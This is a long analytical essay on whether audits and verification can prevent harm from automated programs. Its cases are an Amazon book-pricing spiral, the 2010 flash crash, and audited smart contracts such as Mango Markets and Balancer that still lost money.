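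An example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is easy to adapt to bookselling. In the adapted version, a pricing program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it raises the price of the book to $23 million. Otherwise it keeps searching and leaves the price alone. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. A checker that could judge the safety of every program would have to settle this conjecture and many other problems like it.

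Running the program for any length of time cannot prove it safe either, although seeing the forbidden action would prove it unsafe. Pérez-Acle ran a version of it for up to a million steps without seeing that action.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but a proof about one particular program is still possible, and people often find such proofs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore draws too strong a conclusion when it infers from the theorem that no verifier can certify a general AI system's safe behaviour over all inputs. The same paper notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states.

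The theorem's third condition also fails if the question has a time limit. A computer can find out whether either bookseller's price will pass $1,000 within a year by running 365 rounds, which takes negligible computation because each round is only two multiplications. In general, Pérez-Acle proves, any checker that is always right must, on some programs, do about as much work as running them for the whole period. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so an exhaustive check of even a modest computer may be infeasible.

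In practice, verifiers often accept only programs that they can prove safe. Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier rejects everything else, including some programs that are in fact safe. Difficult cases also seem to be rare unless someone constructs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but a 128-step test missed none. (These figures leave out programs whose safety Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle.)

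A price ceiling is easy to prove even for the Goldbach program. If the program's last step before publishing a price is to replace anything above $200 with $200, the published price can never exceed $200. An auditor can confirm this by checking that every price passes through that step, without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Rice's theorem therefore explains very little about the booksellers. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program and knows the rule it must enforce, but it has no general method of computing the answer. The booksellers, by contrast, needed only one multiplication, but neither of them had both numbers.

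### Three remedies compared

Verifying both programs together would have been the most informative remedy, because it would have revealed the spiral before either program went live and shown how to prevent it. For example, bordeebook's rule could have excluded any rival price calculated from bordeebook's own. But competitors have good reasons to keep their pricing rules secret, and sharing them could raise problems under competition law. Reid and colleagues suggest that a body that sets common rules for a group of organisations could require joint testing in a shared environment. Amazon might have been able to play this role. The result would have been valid only until one seller changed its rule or another seller arrived.

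A seller can simulate its program against many rivals without their cooperation. Bordeebook could have invented a few opponents, and any that undercut its price by less than 21 per cent would have set off the spiral. Reid and colleagues mention using copies of one's own agent as opponents. This would have worked for bordeebook, since two copies of its program raise the price by 61 per cent a round. But two copies of profnath's program slowly lower the price, which would have falsely reassured its designer about high prices. To discover the spiral, the designer would have had to imagine a rival that always charges more, a strategy that even Eisen found puzzling at first.

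Reid and colleagues rate tests with simulated counterparties below joint tests because the results depend heavily on assumptions about how the real counterparties work. Letting someone else choose the opponents partly addresses this problem. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest in which entrants submitted language-model agents before an evaluation under a "veil of ignorance", designed to test how well the agents dealt with unfamiliar partners. This makes it harder to tailor an agent to the test, but the organisers can still only include partners they have thought of or collected.

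A price cap with an alert would have required the least knowledge, because bordeebook could have set one without knowing anything about profnath's program. Suppose bordeebook had capped its price at $200 and the copies had started at $100. Without the cap, bordeebook's price would have reached $204 in the third round, so the program would have charged $200 and alerted its owner. Profnath's price would then have settled at $199.66, so one seller's cap would have limited both prices.

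The cap would not have found the right price. Both copies would have stayed at about $200 until someone read the alert and worked out what had happened. That step can easily fail, as it did at Knight, where 97 emails went unread. A more useful alert would also describe the cause. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) propose verifying a program under stated assumptions before launch, then monitoring those assumptions while it runs and raising an alarm if one fails. For bordeebook, the assumption might be that profnath's price reflects what a copy costs, which a monitor could check by comparing that price with a normal range for such books.

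Amazon now uses controls of this kind. In a discussion started by Seller_jHggFW7LaGppi on its seller forum, an Amazon employee advises sellers to check a product's minimum and maximum prices to prevent pricing errors. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, Seller_SZZ7kF2J6dFba quotes a notice in which Amazon says it has deactivated listings because of suspected errors. Some alerts concern prices that sellers set high on purpose. One seller in the first discussion adds an extra digit to the front of the price of out-of-stock items so that nobody will order them, and always receives the error notice.

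A check against a fixed range can also miss a slow spiral. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates distance from a list of map coordinates. When the line breaks between the points disappear, one version reads only the first point and returns a wrong distance, but no alarm goes off because the values it has read are all plausible. Similarly, if two copies of profnath's program started from $100 and repriced at one round a day, an alert set to go off below $50 would not trigger for nearly seven months.

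## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in about four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points and regained almost all of them in the next quarter of an hour. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), no news about companies or the economy could explain such a rapid fall and recovery. Unlike the booksellers' price spiral, which took weeks and needed only two programs, the crash took minutes and involved thousands of traders. But US regulators found that a program closely involved in it had followed its instructions, as the booksellers' programs had.

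### A sale of 75,000 contracts

The program sold E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund can sell E-minis to protect itself against a fall in the market without selling its shares. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and they all traded on one electronic exchange in Chicago, run by CME Group.

The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, published a joint report in September 2010. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, whose own study is also called *The Flash Crash*, quote its main findings. A fund manager, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The joint report gives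 this sequence, in New York time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling in a volatile market with unusually few standing orders. |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorb the sales. |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | Prices drop steeply, and fast traders start selling contracts they bought earlier. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
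| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier price. |

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. Arbitrageurs passed some of the selling pressure on to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling either individual shares or funds that track the same index. Many individual shares then ran out of buyers even as the E-mini recovered. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according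 to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

The regulators' staff compared the fast traders' exchanges in those 14 seconds to a game of hot potato, because the traders rapidly passed the same contracts to one another. Each of these trades counted as volume, and the program's pace depended only on volume.

### How selling raised the permitted rate of selling

Tying sales to volume is a sensible way to sell a large position, since a busy market can usually absorb more. It works less well when the volume comes from traders passing on contracts that none of them wants to keep.

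The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that unrelated trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, that the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume, and that the price falls by one index point for every 900 contracts the program sells. In the first case, whoever buys a contract from the program keeps it. In the second, fast traders resell it, and it changes hands 15 times within the minute.

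| Minute | Program sells (buyers keep) | Total volume | Program sells (15 trades each) | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 23,500 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 2,115 | 41,725 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 3,755 | 66,329 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 5,970 | 99,544 |

After four minutes, the price has fallen by about 4 points in the first case and 14 in the second, although the program's code is the same in both.

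If each contract changes hands *m* times, each minute's volume is 10,000 plus 0.09 × *m* times the previous minute's volume. Volume levels off if *m* is below about 11, the point at which 0.09 × *m* equals 1, and grows until the order is complete if *m* is above it. An auditor can read the 9 per cent in the program, but *m* depends on other traders, much as each bookseller's program contained only one of the two multipliers.

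The real sale sped up a great deal. Over the previous three days, E-mini volume averaged 2.4 million contracts per 405-minute session. At that pace, 9 per cent of volume is about 530 contracts a minute, and the order would have taken about two hours and 20 minutes instead of the roughly 20 minutes it took. The loop probably caused only part of the difference, because bad news from Europe had already made it a very busy day.

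### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by trading behaviour. Accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much were intermediaries. They called the 16 busiest of these High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. Fundamental Buyers and Fundamental Sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15 per cent of what they had traded. Small Traders traded fewer than ten contracts, and all other accounts, including those of arbitrageurs, were Opportunistic Traders.

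The study identified intermediaries by their behaviour on 3 to 5 May, so the crash could not affect which accounts counted as fast traders. The 16 fast traders made up 34 per cent of volume on those three days and 29 per cent on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference.

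The study then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second. This relationship changed significantly for the Market Makers during the crash, but not for the fast traders as prices fell. The fast traders typically bought just before the price rose and sold just before it fell. From 3 to 5 May they made 34 per cent of all aggressive sales at the bid (those that trade at once with a standing bid), but 55 per cent of those among the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped. The pattern was similar on 6 May. Shortly before the pause they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

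An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible because a habit of selling ahead of small price falls may do little harm when there are plenty of buyers at the next price, but a lot of harm when there are almost none. An auditor who had watched these 16 accounts for the previous three days could have predicted their trading on 6 May fairly well without expecting a crash.

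The records include only completed trades, so they don't show cancelled orders. A statistical test that detects no change also doesn't prove that nothing changed. The study is not independent of the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of it and its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

### Did the sell program cause the crash?

The day after the joint report appeared, the exchange objected. CME Group (2010) described the sale as a legitimate hedge that made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. More than half of it took place while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed had similarly argued earlier that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily (quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*).

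Both companies had an interest in the answer, but their figures are useful. The 5 per cent share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell below 9 per cent whenever trading was speeding up. In the illustrative example with 15 trades per contract, the program's sales drive the whole decline but never exceed about 6 per cent of volume in the four minutes. The sales during the recovery are stronger evidence. The program kept selling under the same rule after the pause and prices rose, so its selling could not have been enough to cause a collapse without a shortage of buyers.

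Size alone does not explain the fall either. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, used a formula based on about 400,000 large share orders to estimate how far a sale of this size should move the market. It predicted a fall of 0.61 per cent, while the actual fall was 5.12 per cent. They suspect that speed made the difference. Two earlier orders of similar size took five and six hours, about 15 times as long. In their explanation, other traders take very fast selling as a sign that terrible news is on its way, and prices recover when no news arrives. If the effect rises in proportion to speed, the predicted fall is about 9 per cent, which is too large. So the speed of the sale could account for the crash, but the estimate is rough. (Kyle is also an author of the account-level study.)

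Aldrich and colleagues support the regulators' account with a simulation. One agent represents ordinary traders and trades at random. Two fast agents sell to every buyer at the best price whenever the price has dropped by two steps. When the ordinary agent was due to act in 80 per cent of periods, none of 100 runs ended in a crash. At 50 per cent, 53 did. Adding selling pressure modelled on the Waddell & Reed order raised the number of crashes to 2 and 68 respectively. The sale made crashes more likely, but the number of ordinary traders mattered far more. The fast agents' rule practically guarantees a crash once ordinary traders leave, so the simulation shows only that this mechanism could have produced one.

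Some critics disputed the description of the program. Sources in Flood's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* say the algorithm belonged to the fund's broker, Barclays Capital, and had handled much larger trades many times without trouble. Eric Hunsader of Nanex, a market data company, said the trading data clearly showed that the algorithm took price into account. The CFTC replied that it had interviewed the fund and the broker and was confident of its description. Nanex also argued that the seller never placed orders designed to trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed, found that half its sell orders were designed to do so.

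Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, put more weight on the link between markets. They present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between futures and shares broke down, which left a seller in one market dependent on the buyers there. Their explanation does not rule out the sell program as a cause, but it adds another condition that the program's designers would have had to foresee.

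### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. According to the allegations, Sarao's program commonly offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices a few steps above the market, 2,400 contracts in all. Prosecutors said that on 6 May 2010 his orders were worth from $170 million to more than $200 million and for a time made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book.

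Aldrich and colleagues tested whether such orders usually move prices. They compared the orders in the book with price changes over the next five seconds, on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at those distances was associated with a price fall of about 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a per cent). Prices fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The government also accused Sarao of spoofing on at least 11 other days, none of which had a comparable fall.

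This makes it unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash, though an average over ordinary days cannot establish what happened on the day of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been reading those distant orders and that their owners may have left the market as a result. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not settle whether his orders caused the crash.

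An audit of Sarao's program could probably have identified the spoofing, because a rule that keeps large orders near the market but moves them before they can trade would be visible in the code. An auditor could hardly have predicted the effect on prices from the code, since economists with the full order book still disagree about it years later.

### What an audit of the sell program could have flagged

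If the CFTC's description is right, anyone who read the sell program would quickly have noticed that it had no minimum price and no maximum number of contracts per minute. A careful reader might also have noticed that the volume figure included the program's own sales and every resale of the same contracts. An audit would also have settled the dispute between the CFTC and Nanex over whether the program took price into account, since that can be determined from the source code.

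It is less clear that an auditor should have called the missing price limit a defect. A fund hedges because it fears a fall in prices, and a program that stops selling when prices fall leaves the fund exposed when it most needs the hedge. The program's instructions seem to have been to sell 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of volume, and it did that. An auditor could have asked whether the fund wanted to sell at any price, but that was a business decision.

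A price limit might not have prevented the crash either. If it had stopped the program when the price was 2 per cent below its starting level, the program would already have sold many thousands of contracts, which the fast traders could have gone on reselling. Stopping it during the steepest fall would have removed less than 5 per cent of sales. A speed limit looks more useful because it breaks the loop directly. With a maximum of 1,000 contracts a minute, the order would have taken at least 75 minutes, however often other traders resold the contracts.

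The auditor would have had to expect something like that afternoon's events to see the need for either limit, and the usual evidence suggested such events were unlikely. If Flood's sources are right, the algorithm had a good record with larger orders, and a backtest on past prices would have left out the resales. Given the size of the order, even the formula Kyle and Obizhaeva published years later predicts only about an eighth of the fall. The auditor would also have needed to know that the 16 busiest intermediaries would hold only about 4,000 contracts between them. Researchers learned this afterwards from records that the fund and its broker could not see. None of the other traders knew how large the order was or that it was only a hedge.

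### The five-second pause and the halts that followed

An exchange control called Stop Logic caused the pause at 2:45:28. Before executing a chain of stop orders, in which each sale triggers the next, the exchange's system checked whether the chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, regardless of who was selling or why. If so, it stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then set a new starting price.

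CME Group credits the trading pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because in their data the market kept falling after trading resumed and turned upwards only about 15 seconds later. For several minutes, one of the stock market's public data feeds had been mixing current prices with old ones that were not marked as old. The market turned just after a short break in this feed. They suggest that the confusing prices may have driven traders away and that the pause may have helped only by letting the feed catch up. They call this preliminary, and the feed's delays may equally have been a symptom of the heavy trading.

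The stock exchanges had no equivalent that day for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR reported that they soon agreed with the SEC on a trial rule that stopped trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The halt came only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger it.

Its replacement, limit-up limit-down, prevents such trades. The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2012, and it took effect in stages from April 2013. For each share, a central system calculates the average price of trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around it. Exchanges may not execute trades outside the band, which is usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and wider for smaller companies and very cheap shares.

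For a share with an average price of $40, the band runs from $38 to $42. If sellers drive the lowest offer down to $38 and nobody buys, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take those offers or the sellers withdraw them in that time. Otherwise the exchange where the share is listed stops trading in it for five minutes, then reopens trading with an auction. The designers wanted the band to block mistaken trades and those caused by a momentary lack of buyers, and it would have prevented Accenture from trading at one cent. They intended the five-minute pause for cases in which the share's value might really have changed and traders needed time to find a new price.

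The rule would have done much less to limit the fall in the market as a whole. It covers shares and exchange-traded funds, not the E-minis that the program was selling. The band also moves with the market. If a fund that tracks the index falls steadily by 5.5 per cent over four and a half minutes, its five-minute average falls by about 2.5 per cent, so the price is only about 3 per cent below the average and trading never stops. Researchers have since tested such halts in simulated markets of language-model traders, where they can run the same fall with and without the rule.

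## Audited smart contracts that still lost money

Trading firms keep their code secret, so nobody can count how often an audit of a trading program prevents a loss. In blockchain finance, the code, audit reports and losses are usually public, so researchers can compare thousands of audited programs with thousands of unaudited ones.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and that is very hard to alter. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets automatically under fixed rules. One or more smart contracts make up a protocol, an online service for trading, lending or investing without a bank or broker. Because victims can rarely reverse a theft, many developers voluntarily pay for an audit before launch.

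### A lending contract and its price feed

Suppose a lending contract accepts a token, X, as security and lends out digital dollars that other users have deposited. It lends up to 75 per cent of the security's value, so a borrower who hands over 1,000 X at $10 each can borrow $7,500. If the price of X falls below about $8.82, the loan exceeds 85 per cent of the security's value, and the contract lets anyone repay the loan and receive the borrower's tokens at a discount. This should protect the depositors without a credit check on the borrower.

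The contract has no direct access to the price of X, so it relies on a price feed, or oracle, which copies prices from exchanges onto the blockchain. If the feed reports $40, the contract will lend $30,000 against the same tokens. When the price returns to $10, the tokens are worth only $10,000. If the borrower keeps the money and abandons them, the depositors lose $20,000, even though the contract followed its rules at every step.

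A faulty feed could cause this, but so could a borrower who buys enough X to push up its price. The feed then passes the higher price to the contract. This is a feedback loop like the one between agents A and B, except that here someone starts it for profit.

A lending contract resembles an autonomous agent because it makes loans and releases collateral without a person approving each action. But it acts only when someone sends it a transaction, and it has no learned parameters, so it should be easier to audit than most trading agents. It is also easier to attack, because attackers can read the code and rehearse on a private copy. The developers may be unable to fix or stop the contract after launch unless they built in a way to do so.

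### Did audited protocols lose money less often?

*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this question, links nearly 10,000 audit reports and records of more than 300 security breaches to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46 per cent of the protocols had hired an auditor before launch. Only 4 per cent suffered a breach within six months of launch, but the average breach cost more than $20 million.

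Audited protocols were breached more often than unaudited ones. Their odds of a breach were about 36 per cent higher after adjustment for size, type of service and other recorded features, though this difference just missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

Selection probably explains the link between audits and breaches, since developers who expect trouble are more willing to pay for an audit. Landsman and colleagues compare audits to police stations, which are more common in high-crime neighbourhoods but don't cause the crime. About 25 per cent of audited protocols used a price feed or other outside data, compared with 12 per cent of unaudited ones. Lending protocols also hired auditors more often, and their odds of a breach were about four times those of otherwise similar protocols.

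The study tried to remove this selection in two ways. It first matched 1,425 audited protocols with 1,425 unaudited ones with similar features. The difference in odds shrank to 16 per cent and was no longer significant. The margin of error runs from an 18 per cent reduction to a 62 per cent increase, so audits might still prevent a useful share of breaches. Matching also balances only the features that researchers can record, which do not include a team's skill.

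The second test used an instrumental variable, an outside event that pushed some protocols towards an audit for reasons unrelated to their own risk. In August 2022 the FBI advised investors to check whether a protocol had had an independent code audit. The advice seems to have mattered most to protocols whose users vote on how to run them, and it raised their audit rate by about 11 percentage points. If audits work, those protocols should have had fewer breaches. The estimated effect was about a quarter of its standard error, so the test could not distinguish a large benefit from a large harm.

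These results show that we can learn little about a protocol's risk from the mere fact that it was audited, though they don't show that audits are useless. One reason is that audits differ so much. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, in *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, examined 160 reports from 26 leading firms and found wide differences in scope definitions, severity labels and checks on repairs.

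Another reason is that many breaches have nothing to do with the audited code. In March 2022, thieves took $615 million from the Ronin Network after obtaining the private keys that authorised transfers. In December 2021, an attacker altered BadgerDAO's website so that users approved harmful transactions and lost about $120 million. A perfect audit of the contracts would not have prevented either loss, but both count as breaches in the study's source data.

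### Larger auditors and bug bounties

Landsman and colleagues found more encouraging results for audits by "top-tier" firms and for bug bounty programmes. They classed an auditor as top-tier if it was among the three largest by market share over the previous six months. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually after launch.

| Review | Method | Estimated effect on breaches |
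|---|---|---|
| Top-tier audit, compared with none | Adjusting for recorded features | Odds 45% higher |
| Top-tier audit, compared with another auditor | Correcting for the choice to have an audit | No significant difference |
| Top-tier audit | Release of ChatGPT as instrument | A 4% risk falls to about 0.03% |
| Top-tier audit | Mix of blockchains as instrument | A 4% risk falls to about 0.05% |
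| Bounty programme | Adjusting for recorded features | Risk 0.4 percentage points lower |
| Bounty programme | Same protocol with and without one | Risk 1.7 points lower |
| Bounty programme | Release of ChatGPT as instrument | Risk 28 points lower |

(The falls from 4 per cent convert the study's coefficients of −1.71 and −1.54 into probabilities for a protocol with average risk.)

The evidence that top-tier audits reduce breaches depends on two instrumental variables. The first is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which let developers check more of their own code. New protocols that kept their code in a public repository then became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor, and the study infers that they suffered more breaches as a result. The second is the difference between blockchains in how many protocols let their users vote, and that analysis covered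 only 192 protocols.

Top-tier audits plausibly prevent some breaches, but these results imply that they prevent more than 98 per cent of them. That is hard to believe, because three leading firms had audited Poly Network before it lost more than $600 million in August 2021. The study also reports that top-tier audits reduced the size of losses, but that estimate is not statistically significant in the main table, though it is in two smaller samples.

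Using ChatGPT as an instrument also requires assuming that it affected breaches only by changing the choice of auditor, but it may have helped thieves search public code. The study uses the same instrument to estimate the effect of bounties, which became more common among protocols with public code. If auditor choice and bounties both affect breaches, the estimate for each includes part of the other's effect.

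The study does not list a protocol's age among its controls, which further weakens the bounty estimates. Nearly 80 per cent of breaches happened within six months of launch, and most bounty programmes start later, so a protocol would tend to have fewer breaches after starting a programme even if nobody ever reported a flaw. Breaches also prompt developers to start programmes, so some protocols started theirs just after their worst month. The estimated 28-point fall in risk can't apply to a typical protocol, whose risk is only 4 per cent.

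Lyandres (2024) summarises the research more cautiously in *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, calling the evidence descriptive and repeating that an audit at launch had no significant link with later breaches or losses. The summary omits the claim that top-tier audits and bounties reduce breaches. That seems about right for now, because the finding on audits in general is sound but imprecise, and the findings on top-tier audits and bounties are promising but need a better test.

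### Mango Markets: correct rules and a false price

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a decentralised exchange, using a method much like the one in the lending example. Prosecutors said he drove up the price of futures tied to MNGO, Mango's own token, and withdrew other people's assets against the inflated value. Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes them as saying that the more he pumped the price, the more he could steal.

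It is unclear what audits Mango had undergone, so the case does not show that any particular auditor failed. But checking the code against its rules would have missed the problem, because the contracts caused harm while working as their designers intended. They valued the position at the reported price and allowed withdrawals up to the limit.

A broader audit might have helped. According to Landsman and colleagues, smart contract audits can include an economic analysis of whether users could profit by manipulating the system. Such an analysis could have revealed that Mango relied on the price of the MNGO token, which one trader could move. It could not have established how much money that would take on a given day in October 2022, because that depended on who was trading MNGO on other exchanges. A cap on withdrawals against MNGO would have limited the loss without requiring that prediction.

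One issue in the court case was whether the code itself defined what users were allowed to do. Eisenberg's lawyers argued that the strategy was legal because the platform permitted the trades. In April 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025.

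Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. They had pointed to staff in Manhattan who helped detect the manipulation and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who could not withdraw tokens, but neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. On wire fraud, the judge also found that Eisenberg had made no material misrepresentation. The ruling did not establish that anything a contract permits is lawful.

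Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) distinguishes conduct on a platform from trades on other exchanges. What a platform's code allows can help decide whether conduct there is fraudulent, because it shapes what users expect of one another. The court did not consider the code relevant to trades on other exchanges, which it judged by their effect on the wider market. A similar distinction applies to audits, since Mango's contracts could enforce rules only on Mango.

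### Balancer: a small error that several audits circled

Balancer is a decentralised exchange where users trade with pools of tokens at prices set by a formula instead of an order book. On 3 November 2025 an attacker used an arithmetic flaw to drain pools in its second version. According to BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026), losses exceeded $125 million, including those of other projects that had copied the code, and about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

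The flaw was in how the code rounded numbers. Smart contracts generally calculate in whole units and drop any fraction. A 5 per cent increase turns 10 million units into exactly 10.5 million, but it leaves 10 units at 10 instead of 10.5, so the whole increase is lost. One unit may be worth far less than a cent, but the pricing formula used the rounded figures, and the errors distorted prices when a pool was nearly empty. An attacker who could get a pool into that state could profit from many such errors in a row.

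Four independent firms had reviewed parts of this code. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) describe the work of their audit firm, OpenZeppelin, and *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes the work of Trail of Bits.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February to March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits the first pools, in which the rounding is harmless. |
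| April 2021 | Trail of Bits finds similar rounding problems and writes guidance on avoiding them. |
| July 2021 | Developers add a type of pool in which the rounding is dangerous. |
| August to September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits changes to an older type of pool. Developers add two more affected types during and just after this audit. |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits audits one of the new types and reports the rounding, with "undetermined severity". |
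| September 2022 | Trail of Bits audits the type that the attacker later targets, but the mathematical library is outside the scope. |
| November 2025 | The attacker drains the pools. |

According to a comment in the original code, there would be no rounding error unless developers changed another function. Developers changed that function in the new pools to account for exchange rates between tokens. The first audit had therefore approved code that was safe under a stated assumption, which later code broke. An automatic test of that assumption, run after every change, could have flagged the problem in July 2021.

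Unlike Mango's loss, this one came from a plain defect in how the code rounded numbers. Trail of Bits caught it in one type of pool but could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there. That depended on the pool's settings and on how little money it held, and traders could change how much it held. The safest response is to fix the rounding without waiting for proof that it is dangerous, but the label "undetermined severity" does not make the fix sound urgent. Trail of Bits says the industry did not consider rounding a major risk in 2021, and that the firm now gives lower marks to code without a thorough rounding strategy.

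Formal verification would have needed a better specification than the usual rule that rounding must favour the protocol. According to Trail of Bits, that rule can miss problems that arise only over several operations. A stronger invariant might be that no sequence of trades lets a user take out more value than they put in, but this is much harder to prove because the proof has to cover every order in which trades could arrive.

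Both firms sell audits and have an interest in showing that the flaw was outside their scope. But the dates of the code changes and the scope of each audit are on record, so outsiders can check most of this account.

### Why continuous bounties might do better

Brener and colleagues conclude that developers should keep at least one auditor long term to follow the code as it changes. A bug bounty is another way to do this, since it has no end date and covers the live system, including code, settings and connections to other protocols that did not exist at launch. A conventional audit usually lasts two to four weeks and examines the code in a test environment.

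Auditors and bounty hunters also have different incentives. Auditors charge a fixed fee whatever they find. Landsman and colleagues estimate that a large auditor's market share is about 4 percentage points lower three months after a client suffers a breach, with no significant effect after six months. Bounty hunters earn nothing unless they find a flaw, and they earn more for a serious one. In 2022 one of them received $10 million for reporting a flaw in Wormhole, which moves assets between blockchains.

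Audit contests may also bring more people to the code. Code4rena, which runs short contests with prizes, says about 70 reviewers take part in each, whereas an ordinary audit team might have two to four. But contests are not continuous, and a crowd can still miss things. Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee* describes an attack on KyberSwap, an exchange that had gone through several expert reviews and an audit competition.

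A rounding flaw in Balancer stayed in public code for more than four years, so long scrutiny does not guarantee that an honest person finds a flaw first. A bug bounty has to compete with what a thief could take, and small protocols may attract few skilled bug hunters. Developers also have to sort genuine reports from many worthless ones.

Bounties seem less suited to a weakness like Mango's. A hunter can demonstrate a rounding error on a private copy of the contracts, but the copy does not include the traders on other exchanges who would resist or follow a price change. To show on the live market that an attacker could afford to move the price, the hunter would have to manipulate it.

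Developers can also keep testing the code themselves. Trail of Bits recommends fuzzing, in which a tool generates and tries huge numbers of inputs to find one that breaks an invariant. It adds that developers often build such tests and then stop maintaining them, and that they should update the tests after every change to the code and every new kind of attack on another protocol. Language models make frequent review cheaper. In an experiment by Landsman and colleagues, GPT-4.1 found 84 per cent of known flaws in a set of contracts, compared with 63 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now out of date. The contracts came from public sources, so the models may have seen some of the flaws in training, which makes the results weaker evidence of how well they find new ones.

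Trail of Bits recommends controls that work even when every review has failed, such as limits on how fast money can leave and a way to pause the contracts. Others took emergency measures that recovered some of the money for Balancer's users. AMBCrypto reported that Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, changed its software and recovered $12.8 million. StakeWise, another protocol, recovered about $20 million.

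A trading firm could not easily run a public bounty programme, because rivals would see its code and could profit from it without reporting anything. The firm could instead invite a few outsiders to attack its agent in a private simulation and pay them for each failure they caused. They would look for harmful market conditions as well as mistakes in the code.

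## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

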